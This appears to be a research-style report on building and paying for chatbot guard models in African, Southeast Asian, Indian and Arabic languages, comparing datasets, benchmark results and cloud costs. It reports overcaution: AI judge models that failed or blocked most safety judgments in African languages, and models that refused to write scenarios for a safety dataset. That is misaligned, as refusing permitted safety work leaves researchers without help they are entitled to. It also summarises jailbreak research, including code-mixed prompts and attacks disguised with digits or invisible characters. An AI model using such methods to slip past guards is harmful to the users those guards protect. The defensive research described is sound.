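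She separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a biological attack. Deployment risks come from how institutions use the system and on whom. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model that passes every test for model risks can still cause deployment harms in a new country, because the people and institutions around it are different.

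Safety rules also depend on the institutions around them. A company's transparency report may change nothing unless journalists read it, regulators can investigate and courts can order a remedy. Orembo also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, a mistake that safety tests rarely catch because they leave out the languages concerned.

She wants a regional safety institute that works through the African Union. Few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own testing body, so the institute would pool experts and build on existing African Union policies on data and AI. Civil society groups would take part because they often see harm before officials do. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* calls for something similar, as do the African panellists in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*,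 who also asked for access to models so they could evaluate them.

Access is a serious obstacle to testing closed models. The existing AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, rely on voluntary arrangements with companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, says it is unclear whether the US review plan even allows companies to share models with foreign governments. Open guard models don't have this obstacle. A university in Kampala can download Shieldstral today, but it still needs computing power, labelled messages and paid staff to measure how often the model misses harm in Luganda.

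For open safety tools, Orembo's argument is mainly about the cost of producing evidence. A regional institute looks like good value for this, because one Swahili test set could serve developers in several countries. But her own distinction limits what the institute could do. If the risk depends on local courts, clinics and welfare offices, a test in one country won't show whether the system is safe in another. The institute could share test sets and methods, but someone in each country would still have to study how people use the system there. A guard model wouldn't help much with her welfare example either, because a wrongful refusal of benefits can be politely worded.

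### Replies to this view

One reply is that free tools help supply the missing skills. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-source software cut costs for the United States and also gave generations of engineers a shared body of knowledge. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), panellists from Meta, the African Union and the German development agency GIZ said that open-source AI gives young innovators tools they could not otherwise afford. Meta publishes open models and has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. A student can change one sentence of a policy, run an open guard model again and see which verdicts change. The student still needs a computer, and probably a teacher who knows which mistakes matter.

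Support can also create dependence. Anthony and colleagues warn that courting investment from big technology companies can undermine a country's plans for its own digital infrastructure, especially when the contracts let the companies take data and talent abroad. Kraprayoon's computing credits carry a milder version of this risk. When a grant ends, developers keep the downloaded model, but the credits run out and they have to pay for servers themselves. Funders can reduce the problem by paying for things that last, such as labelled datasets and local teachers, though these take longer to produce and datasets go out of date.

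A third reply is that developers in rich countries lack many of the same things. A five-person start-up in Ohio probably has no safety specialist either. Anthony and colleagues say that many of the harms they describe also affect marginalised communities in Europe and North America. If size explains most of the difficulty, funders should help small developers everywhere. Location probably still makes the work harder for the Kisumu team, because the Ohio team has reliable power and works in the language that most safety tests use.

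### What this view predicts

If free tools need money, training and institutions behind them, we would expect many more developers to download guard models than to use them in a working service. The gap should be widest where staff, computing and labelled data are scarcest. A more accurate model should make little difference to teams held back by something other than accuracy. Developers who also receive money or training should do clearly better than similar developers who receive only the tool.

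The view also implies that programmes supplying only one input will often disappoint their funders. Computing credits won't help much if nobody can write a policy, nor will a course on writing policies if the graduates can't afford to run the model.

If Orembo is right that relying on evidence from elsewhere is a problem, testing guard models on local messages should give results that differ enough from the makers' scores to change which model developers choose or where they set its threshold. If local tests mostly confirm the published scores, this reliance is less of a problem for guard models than she suggests.

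Programmes tend to choose promising applicants, who might have succeeded without help, so the success of supported teams doesn't by itself show that the support helped. Comparing these teams with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more informative. If those applicants built equally good safeguards with the free tools, that would be strong evidence against this view.

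## The view that safety tools should be built where they will be used

Money and training could help the team in Kisumu run an imported guard model, but people elsewhere would still have chosen what it learned to flag. Supporters of building safety tools locally want the people who live with the results to define the harm categories, supply or check the training examples, and train the models.

### What translated examples leave out

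Many guard models for other languages learn from machine-translated English examples. This works reasonably well for requests that are dangerous everywhere, such as requests for help building a bomb, but less well for harms that no English-speaking author thought to include.

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of a user asking whether it is OK to eat frog meat. A model trained mostly on Western text may answer that frog is safe and a delicacy, which conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that leading guard models let through even though it assumed every Indonesian is Muslim. The Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in neighbouring Thailand, so advice on its timing that is right for one country is wrong for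 the other.

These examples are milder than most of what guard models are meant to detect, since an answer about frog meat may only offend someone. But *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews more serious failures. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when the attacker mixed languages within a sentence, as many people do every day. Models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures also gave answers that local annotators judged harmful or insensitive.

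*TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, warns that support for a language doesn't guarantee reliable results in its regional varieties. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a Singaporean guard model that caught unsafe text containing local slang and acronyms after OpenAI's moderation service had missed it.

If supporters of building safety tools locally are right, a guard model trained on local examples should beat one of similar size trained on translated examples, and the gap should be widest on harms specific to the place where the tool is used.

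### Building AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (October 2026) is the largest African attempt so far to collect such examples. Earlier test sets, such as UbuntuGuard, usually hold only a few hundred items per language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues, many of them members of the African language-technology community Masakhane, produced about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

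AfriGuard's ten harm categories draw on JailbreakBench, an English test suite; the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic; and the advice and work of two experts on AI governance in Africa. Nine of the categories also appear in JailbreakBench or the American policies. Only "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, comes solely from an African source. AfriGuard is therefore local mostly in its scenarios.

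The team used Grok 3, a language model from xAI, to write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in the countries where people speak it. Other models had too little information about current events in those countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers from the country then rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. In nine languages, at least 98.8% of the ratings were 3 or higher out of 5. The share was lower for Wolof, at 84.8% for plausibility and 86.0% for authenticity.

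Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English for every scenario. One Swahili scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid organisations serving refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. One safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there legally, and one unsafe prompt is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Because both are set in Goma, a guard model can't do well by flagging every mention of the city.

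Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe and chose its main harm category, and a language coordinator helped settle the category. Grok 3 also wrote a model answer to each prompt. Google Translate turned everything into the local language, and annotators corrected unnatural phrasing and changes of meaning. The project employed 30 annotators and ten coordinators.

All three annotators agreed on the safe/unsafe label for 98.8% of prompts. Agreement was probably this high because the team asked annotators to review their labels where agreement was low at first, and because Grok 3's instructions called for prompts that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal", which leaves few borderline cases. A question like the one about how much weedkiller is dangerous to swallow would have divided the annotators more, and developers need to know how a guard model handles such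 questions.

### Small models trained on AfriGuard

Azime and colleagues used the data to train AfroXLMR-Guard, an encoder model (a small language model that classifies text but doesn't write it). It has 270 million parameters and is based on a model that earlier researchers had adapted to African languages. One version labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and another assigns a harm category. For extra training data, the team generated English prompts about 40 African countries, but no human annotators checked these prompts.

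Azime and colleagues report that AfroXLMR-Guard is competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a model 33 times its size. But ShieldGemma 9B is a weak baseline, because it averaged a weighted F1 of 53.1 on the African-language prompts, and random guessing on an evenly split test would score about 50. AfroXLMR-Guard was also trained on prompts from the same generator as the test prompts, though the test scenarios were new to it. Its main advantage is that a team with little computing power can run it.

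The second tool is a refusal detector, which labels whether a chatbot refused a prompt. Researchers need one because the large models they would otherwise use as judges often fail to return a judgment. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to assess answers to unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of the judgments failed or were blocked. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 36%, compared with 5% in English. Only GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost all of the judgments.

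The AfriGuard detector scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The older detector was not trained on African languages and could process only 512 tokens. However, Grok 3 generated the refusals in both the training and test data, so the new detector may do worse on the clumsier refusals of real chatbots.

The team also fine-tuned chatbots to answer more safely. Plain training used prompts paired with good answers. Structured training also taught the chatbot to state whether the prompt was safe and name the harm category before answering. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings, from 0 to 100, of two chatbots' answers in African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B is a Qwen model adapted to African languages, and Tiny Aya Earth comes from the Canadian company Cohere.

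| Chatbot | Training on AfriGuard | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Structured | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Plain | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | None | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Structured | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |

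Structured training made Tiny Aya Earth safer but made AfriqueQwen worse on every measure. Plain training made both safer, so a small developer should probably try it first. The results may depend on the training settings, which the team didn't tune carefully.

The dataset was meant to supply local knowledge, but the scores for cultural understanding fell in all four cases, slightly for Tiny Aya Earth and heavily for AfriqueQwen. This may be because the chatbots learned from answers that Grok 3 wrote and native speakers only checked and corrected in translation. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's safety labels in three languages, but they didn't check its cultural scores.

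### SEA-Guard

SEA-Guard, published in February 2026 by researchers at VISTEC in Thailand, AI Singapore and Google, relies on automation to build a much larger dataset than AfriGuard's. It has about 870,000 examples in each of Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. AfriGuard's human-checked training set has about 9,600 prompts in total across its ten languages.

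The process starts with a request for a particular kind of example, such as a harmful question about a festival in Thailand. A language model turns the request into detailed guidelines, like those for human annotators. A second model, trained for the region, uses these to write the prompt in the voice of a person of a given country, age and sex. Four models then write answers.

To label an example, a model reasons through it ten times, each time scoring it on a five-point scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The software averages the ten scores. An average below 0.33 counts as safe, one above 0.66 as harmful, and anything between as sensitive. If four runs give 0.5, four give 0.75 and two give 1, the average is 0.7 and the example is labelled harmful. This method is over a hundred times slower than an ordinary guard model that reasons once, so it is practical only for preparing data.

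Next, the team removed examples that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence. In synthetic data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard model can learn to classify prompts by their grammar instead of their meaning. The Goma pair in AfriGuard has this pattern, which suggests that AfriGuard would benefit from a similar filter.

Finally, 32 native speakers checked 100 examples each, roughly one in 2,000. They rated 79.5% as high quality and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

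Tasawong and colleagues trained guard models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. The next table compares two of them with other models on SEA-SafeguardBench, a cultural test that Tasawong also helped to create. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all thresholds, so they can't be compared with F1 scores. The middle column covers the hardest prompts, which ask for culturally sensitive text in Southeast Asian languages.

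| Guard model | All cultural prompts | Hardest local-language prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 80.0 | 61.7 | 74.3 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 79.4 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 78.0 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.6 | 47.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 75.4 | 49.0 | 70.1 |
| LionGuard 2 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 63.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 |

SEA-Guard 4B beats Qwen3Guard 4B by 12 points on the hardest prompts, but by only 2 points on prompts in a test of ordinary harms. Supporters of local building would expect this pattern, though the new safety data may not explain all of it, because SEA-Guard 4B also started from a version of Qwen already adapted to the region. The small gap between SEA-Guard 4B and ShieldGemma 27B on prompts shows that size can make up for some missing local data, but few small developers can run a model that large.

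A safety tool built in a region may not suit the whole region. LionGuard 2, which was designed for Singapore, does poorly on a test that covers the neighbouring countries.

Tasawong and colleagues decided not to train a 0.5B version, arguing that models this small are unreliable and can label everything as safe. They cite PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B, which has the lowest average score on prompts of any downloadable model in their comparison. But that model was trained largely on translated data, which could also contribute to its low score. The Arabic filter FanarGuard offers a fairer comparison because Fatehkia and colleagues trained different sizes on the same data. On ordinary harms in Arabic, the 0.4B version scored 81 F1 and the 2B version 82. When both predicted people's ratings of cultural fit on a five-point scale, the smaller version was off by 0.97 points on average and the larger by 0.81.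 A very small model may therefore be adequate for detecting ordinary harms but poor at assessing whether text fits local norms.

SEA-Guard leaves out Khmer and Lao because neither language had a safety test the team could use to measure results. A project meant to fill the gap in safety data therefore again excluded the languages with the least of it. No one can responsibly offer a guard model in Lao until someone writes a safety test in that language.

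### Indian, Arabic and Latin American efforts

India's closest counterpart is IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages and English. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) at L3Cube Labs in Pune fine-tuned Google's 4B Gemma 3 on two modest graphics cards through the data-science site Kaggle. Their data comes from the Nvidia dataset that *CultureGuard* (Joshi, 2025) describes, and Joshi worked on both projects. IndicGuard averaged a weighted F1 of 88.0 on prompts, about 5.6 points higher than Nvidia's model.

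The cultural examples were originally in Hindi, and Google Translate was used to put them into the other languages. A Tamil speaker in Chennai therefore gets a guard model trained on northern India's sensitivities translated into Tamil, which is the problem that building tools locally is supposed to solve.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard never flagged a harmless prompt on XSTest, a test set that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The published percentages fit a test in which only one of 450 prompts was labeled harmless, although XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts. The labels were probably wrong, so neither the perfect score nor the reported 41% rate of missed harm can be trusted. A local developer should check a local guard model as carefully as an imported one.

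FanarGuard, from Qatar, took its cultural topics from answers that users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, had flagged as out of step with Arab norms. The team grouped these answers into themes, including gender roles, minorities, politics and religion. These themes raise the question of whose norms a local tool should enforce, since a filter built on majority views could block accurate information for a religious minority or a critic of the government. FanarGuard scores harm and cultural fit separately, so a developer can use the harm score alone.

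*AraGuard-E4B* covers standard Arabic and the major dialects, but its 14 harm categories follow an international list from the industry group MLCommons. Brazilian researchers have fine-tuned a guard model for Portuguese. For Latin American Spanish, *LatAm-RT* offers 284 test prompts with three levels of local detail. A developer could use them to check whether an existing guard model handles local fraud or political rumours.

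### How much local data is enough

CREST, from the Indian company Repello AI, is the strongest challenge to building a separate guard model for each region. Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained it on 13 languages with plenty of digital text and aimed to cover 100, including many low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data.

They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and fed them to XLM-R, a multilingual encoder model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language and used a clustering program to sort the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, such as Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, and trained the guard model on translations of about 30,000 English examples.

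On six translated tests, the larger CREST model averaged 86.3 F1 in English and 83.9 in Hausa, a language not included in its safety training. In two low-resource languages, direct training scored higher than transfer from Hindi for Assamese (84.7 vs. 83.9) but slightly lower for Sindhi (85.6 vs. 86.1).

So for ordinary harms, a team working in Assamese might gain little from translating a training set of its own. But Bansal and Mishra trained and tested on machine-translated text, so their experiment can't show what examples written by Assamese speakers would add.

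CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a cultural harm test that wasn't machine-translated. The smaller model scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8, while DuoGuard, a rival about the size of the larger CREST model, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the weakness. They have released only the smaller model, which averaged 79.1 in Hausa on the translated tests.

IndicGuard's results also suggest that transfer to new languages has limits. Its F1 scores for prompts averaged 88.0 in the languages it was trained on, but ranged from 75.3 in Konkani to 83.9 in Nepali across six Indian and neighbouring languages that were not in its training data.

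A developer with little money should therefore start with the local test that any guard model needs anyway. If a model like CREST misses local harms, the developer can collect training examples of those harms. More data doesn't always help. SEA-Guard's results didn't improve steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 examples per language, and clear gains appeared only at a million.

### What local builders still import

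Critics can fairly say that "local" tools are still largely foreign. AfriGuard needed Grok 3, Google Translate, Nvidia's data-centre chips for training and an OpenAI model for judging. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the work, and Cohere gave access to its models. The other projects are similar. SEA-Guard builds on models from Alibaba and Google, and FanarGuard used Google Translate, along with Alibaba, Google and Cohere models to judge its training data.

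Much of this dependence ends when the work is finished, because downloaded copies keep working. Updating the model is harder. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models refused to write the scenarios, so a stricter refusal policy at one American company could make the dataset difficult to extend in the same way.

The dependence on Grok 3 for scenario ideas is more serious, because rejecting unrealistic scenarios doesn't add missing ones. If Grok 3 has little information about land disputes in rural Senegal, the dataset will have few examples of them, however carefully three Wolof speakers check the rest. Of the ten languages, Wolof had the least text in the web collection that the team consulted, and the weakest scenario ratings.

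Azime and colleagues used generated prompts to spare people the unpleasant work of inventing hundreds of requests about abuse and violence. Real chats are another source of examples. Of the first 1,104 prompts in FanarGuard's test set, 822 came from chats in which users had flagged the answer, and people wrote another 198 by hand. A small developer whose chatbot is already running could collect complaints in the same way, if its users agree.

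## What it costs to run a guard model

Wherever a guard model comes from, someone has to pay for a machine to run it. Researchers tend to publish the cost per message, which covers only the time the machine spends checking messages. A small developer who rents a machine pays by the month, including the hours when it is idle, so the actual cost can be much higher than the published figure implies.

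### Cost per message and cost per month

Suppose a machine rents for P dollars an hour and takes t milliseconds to check one message. An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so a machine that is never idle checks 3,600,000 / t messages an hour. Each one costs P × t / 3,600,000 dollars, and a million of them cost:

cost per million messages = P × t / 3.6

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this method but prints the divisor as 3,600. With that divisor, a million checks at 24.3 milliseconds each on a $1.006-an-hour machine would cost less than a cent. Dividing by 3.6 gives $6.80, the figure in the paper's results. The other results also fit 3.6, except for the cheapest classifier, which should cost $0.19 per million checks, not the printed $0.17. Two of the paper's GPU models therefore cost about 41 and 72 times as much as that classifier, rather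 than 45 and 80 times.

The prices are Amazon's standard cloud rates on 15 December 2025. A machine with a GPU, the graphics chip that most AI models run on, cost $1.006 an hour. A small machine with only a CPU, an ordinary processor, cost $0.202 an hour.

The GPU machine costs $1.006 an hour, which is $24.14 a day or about $734 a month. If the farm-advice chatbot sends it 1,000 messages a day, each check costs 2.4 cents, or about $24,000 per million. Each check takes 24.3 milliseconds, so the machine is busy for only about 24 seconds a day. If it were always busy, checks would cost $6.80 per million.

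On a machine rented at a flat rate, checking the chatbot's answers as well as the users' questions doubles the guard model's work but doesn't raise the rent. Checking only one message in four saves no money unless the machine is already full or the team pays by the message.

The table compares daily bills. The last column shows the bill for a shared hosted service, in which one provider runs the guard model for many customers. It is calculated from an invented price of 10 cents per 1,000 checks.

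| Checks a day | Rented GPU machine | Rented CPU machine | Hosted service (hypothetical price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $24.14 | $4.85 | $0.01 |
| 1,000 | $24.14 | $4.85 | $0.10 |
| 10,000 | $24.14 | $4.85 | $1.00 |
| 100,000 | $24.14 | $4.85 | $10.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $24.14 | $4.85 | $100.00 |

One machine can handle even the volume in the bottom row if each check takes about 50 milliseconds and messages arrive evenly, though real traffic is always somewhat uneven. At the assumed price, the hosted service is cheaper than the GPU machine up to about 241,000 checks a day, and cheaper than the CPU machine up to about 48,000. A service that charged ten times as much would still be cheaper than the GPU machine up to 24,000 checks a day. For a chatbot with a few thousand users, renting a GPU just for a guard model is nearly always the more expensive choice.

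But a shared service adds network delay, which Majhi and colleagues put at 30 to 90 milliseconds even between data centres in the same cloud region. Requests may also have to queue. Users' messages leave the developer's control, and the provider can raise its price or close the service.

A free API costs nothing per message, and the developer doesn't need a machine to run it. OpenAI has long offered its moderation API free to developers who use its platform, but OpenAI chose the categories. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that the 2024 version scored an F1 of 61.4 on ToxicChat, 37.8 on another English test and 12.1 on a third. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between OpenAI's categories and the test makers'. Even so, a developer should test the free option on its own messages before relying on it.

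Developers who want their own machine can pay 60% to 90% less by renting spare capacity, according to Majhi and colleagues. That would bring the GPU machine down to between $73 and $294 a month. But the cloud company may take the machine back at any time, and the chatbot then has to stop or run without the guard model.

### Classifiers that need no GPU

The GPU machine costs five times as much as the CPU machine, so whether a guard can run without a GPU matters a great deal to a small developer. Majhi and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. They collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks.

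Their CPU classifiers are much simpler than language models. They count words and fragments of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which patterns of counts are associated with attacks. One type, a support vector machine (SVM), finds the boundary that best separates attacks from harmless prompts. Another, LightGBM, adds up the results of many small decision trees. The researchers compared these classifiers with three neural models running on a GPU: Mamba-130M, DeBERTa-v3 and Google's Gemma 2 2B, each further trained to detect attacks.

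The researchers tested the classifiers on three kinds of attack. For familiar attacks, they took the training and test prompts from all nine sources. For unfamiliar attacks, they trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on the other five. For disguised attacks, they replaced letters with digits, misspelled words and inserted invisible characters.

| Model | Machine | Milliseconds per message | Cost per million | Familiar (F1) | Unfamiliar (F1) | Disguised (F1) |
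|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | CPU | 3.4 | $0.19 | 96.4 | 42.4 | 91.0 |
| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 | $2.77 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 94.8 |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 | $6.80 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 92.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 | $7.68 | 96.3 | 64.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GPU | 48.5 | $13.54 | 97.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 |

The cheapest classifier, LightGBM, comes within a point of the most expensive on familiar attacks but misses 73% of unfamiliar ones. It classifies by counting words, so it has no basis for judging words that were not in its training data. It labelled most of these unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence.

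Mamba's 98.1 is slightly below the 98.5 that a model would score by flagging every prompt, because 97% of the prompts in that test are attacks. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its training data may also have included prompts from some of the "unfamiliar" sources, because the researchers used one trained version of Mamba for all three tests. That could have raised its score substantially, since Gemma's score on the same test rose from 79.5 to 99.7 when its training data included prompts from all nine sources.

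The results for disguised attacks are even less certain. LightGBM scores 94.8 in the main comparison but 34.6 on the same kind of test in an appendix. On the unfamiliar attacks, it scores 41.2 in the main comparison but 99.1 in the appendix. Different training data would explain both gaps. If so, the safest conclusion is that a word-counting classifier works well on the kinds of messages it trained on and poorly on others. One could be very useful to a developer with plenty of labelled messages from its own users, but few small developers have those.

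Majhi and colleagues then combined LightGBM and Mamba in a cascade called GuardChain. A list of suspicious text patterns handles the obvious cases. LightGBM checks the rest and sends a message to Mamba only when LightGBM's score is within a set distance of 0.5. With a distance of 0.05, the cascade scored 47.8 on unfamiliar attacks. Widening the distance to 0.15 raised the cascade's result to 57.3 and sent a fifth of the messages to the GPU. LightGBM had confidently classified 72% of the attacks as safe, so they never reached Mamba.

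The cascade also scored lower than LightGBM alone on familiar attacks, at 91.1 against 96.8. Nearly all of that loss appeared when the researchers put the pattern list in front of LightGBM, so a developer who copies the design should probably leave the list out or test it carefully.

The researchers estimate that, for unfamiliar attacks, the cascade costs $3.58 per million messages, compared with $6.80 for sending everything to Mamba. A large platform could use the cascade to save money by renting fewer GPUs. A small developer would still have to keep one GPU running for the occasional uncertain message, so its bill would stay at about $734 a month and it might as well use that GPU for every message.

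All these dollar figures are estimates, and real costs per message would probably be higher. Majhi and colleagues timed the CPU classifiers on a 32-core server and the neural models on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, but applied the prices of much smaller machines. All the tests were in English.

### Memory and waiting time

A guard model has to fit in the machine's memory. Each parameter commonly takes up two bytes, so a guard with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 GB and one with 8 billion needs about 16 GB, plus some working space. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the larger model's 16 GB to 4 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

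Islam and Surdeanu built LEG, a family of small encoder models that label a prompt and highlight the words that explain the label. They compared its speed and memory use with those of other guards on an H100, a newer chip than the A100. They measured some of the other guards themselves and took the figures for DuoGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner from earlier papers.

| Guard model | Parameters | Milliseconds per prompt | GPU memory |
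|---|---|---|---|
| LEG xs | 22 million | 7.8 | 1.0 GB |
| LEG base | 86 million | 8.3 | 1.7 GB |
| LEG large | 304 million | 14.6 | 3.1 GB |
| DuoGuard | 500 million | 16.5 | – |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 770 million | 32.0 | 3.7 GB |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 57.9 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 58.9 | – |
| GuardReasoner | 1 to 8 billion | 26.7 to 35.8 | 78 GB |

The bottom row is misleading. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides, which even an H100 can't do in 36 milliseconds for a single prompt. That figure is probably an average over many prompts processed together, so it is a poor guide to how long one user would wait. The 78 GB is probably what the serving software reserved on an 80 GB card, since a 1-billion-parameter model needs only a few gigabytes. A developer relying on the table might rule out a model that would fit on a much cheaper card.

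Timings also vary between laboratories. Majhi and colleagues measured 41.3 milliseconds for the small Llama Guard 3 on the older A100, while the figure in the table is 58.9 milliseconds on the newer H100, so differences of that size between papers mean little.

Small guards lose some accuracy, though less than their size suggests. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on one English dataset and tested it on another, WildGuardMix. LEG large scored 79.0, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 at 76.8, and LEG xs scored 69.7. On ToxicChat, LEG xs scored only 56.6. AfroXLMR-Guard is slightly smaller than LEG large, so it should need about as much memory.

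On a GPU, the delay hardly matters to a chatbot's users, because two checks at 59 milliseconds each add only about an eighth of a second. On a CPU, the delay can matter a lot. Majhi and colleagues found that Mamba took 1.7 seconds per message without a GPU, partly because the software fell back on a slow step-by-step method. They put the cost at $336 per million messages, about 50 times the GPU figure.

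Yet a team with 1,000 messages a day would keep that machine busy for less than half an hour a day. It would pay about $521 a month, less than for the GPU machine, so a model that costs more per million messages can still cost less per month. A guard better suited to CPUs might run on the $0.202-an-hour machine, for about $147 a month. On the $521 machine, users would wait an extra 3.4 seconds if the team checked both questions and answers.

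Reasoning guards cost more to run because writing out their reasoning takes time on the GPU machine. If each check took three seconds, a million checks would cost $838. The extra time would matter little to a small service that already rents a machine, but a busy service would need many more machines. Batching, in which a GPU processes many messages at once, lowers the cost per message, but only a service with steady traffic has enough messages to batch.

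### Adding a guard to a GPU that is already running

A developer who hosts an open-weight chatbot already pays for a GPU. LEG large would use about 3 GB of that GPU's memory and, if the service has little traffic, add nothing to the rent. But a guard with 8 billion parameters needs at least 16 GB, and a 9-billion-parameter chatbot needs 18 GB. Without compression, the two won't fit together on a 24 GB card, so the developer would have to rent a larger card or a second machine.

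Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that relies mostly on computation done by the chatbot's own model. As the model processes each token, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. A small added network reads these numbers from several layers, combines them and gives the text a risk score. The Alibaba team trains only this network, not the chatbot's model.

The team ran Qwen models of 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters with and without PGuard, handling eight requests at a time. PGuard reduced the text produced per second by at most 2.9% across versions and prompt lengths. In a separate comparison with the GPUs fully loaded, it raised the cost of serving text by 3.6% and of serving images with text by 1.9%. Running a second large guard model raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the chatbot alone. PGuard's average F1 on text was 84.8, and Qwen3Guard's was 84.0.

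On a fully busy machine that costs $734 a month, 3.6% is about $26 a month, while a cost of 2.7 times the original adds as much as $1,250. A small developer's GPU is rarely busy, so most of that saving would never appear on its bill, and the memory saving matters more. PGuard's parameters take up no more than 0.41 GB per GPU, although one version needs up to about 3 GB of working space.

*PGuard* also helps when answers appear word by word. Of the harmful answers it caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough for the application to stop most of the answer. But it raises more false alarms than some separate guards do. The better versions for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 10% for Qwen3Guard.

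PGuard suits only teams that host their own model, because it reads the model's inner layers, and companies that sell access to a chatbot over the internet don't let customers see those. Each chatbot model also needs its own trained version of PGuard. The Alibaba team has so far connected it to one serving program, SGLang, and is working on another. A team that fine-tunes its chatbot would have to check that PGuard still works, since fine-tuning changes the numbers PGuard reads.

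### Access to GPUs in Africa

Most published figures on GPU access concern Africa. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, analysed usage data on 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the African network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs at their workplace. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, and most of them could afford about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free online service with usage limits.

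According to Tsado and Lee, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an old A100, or about $16 an hour. Another of their examples implies about $33. A single A100 normally rents for a few dollars an hour, so these are probably prices for servers with several GPUs, which people use for training. Running the $1.006-an-hour machine all month would leave $266 of the $1,000. The 4% could therefore afford to run a guard model around the clock, even if they couldn't afford to train a large one.

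The 95% are harder to judge. Free Colab sessions suit experiments, but they end after a while, so a team can't use them to guard a live service. Some of these people are students who have no service to guard. Others may have avoided building one because they couldn't pay for a machine, and the two groups look the same in usage data. Tsado also runs an organisation that promotes installing GPUs in Africa, which gives him a reason to stress the shortage.

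Chege's essay for Brookings quotes a 2024 report that puts the price of an A100 at 22% of GDP per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. These percentages look too low for a purchase price and may refer to a period of rental. Kenya's GDP per person is a little over $2,000, so 75% is about $1,600, and a new A100 has sold for $10,000 or more. Yearly rent is a more useful comparison for guard models. The GPU machine costs about $8,800 a year, around four times Kenya's GDP per person, and the CPU machine costs about $1,770, somewhat less than Kenya's GDP per person.

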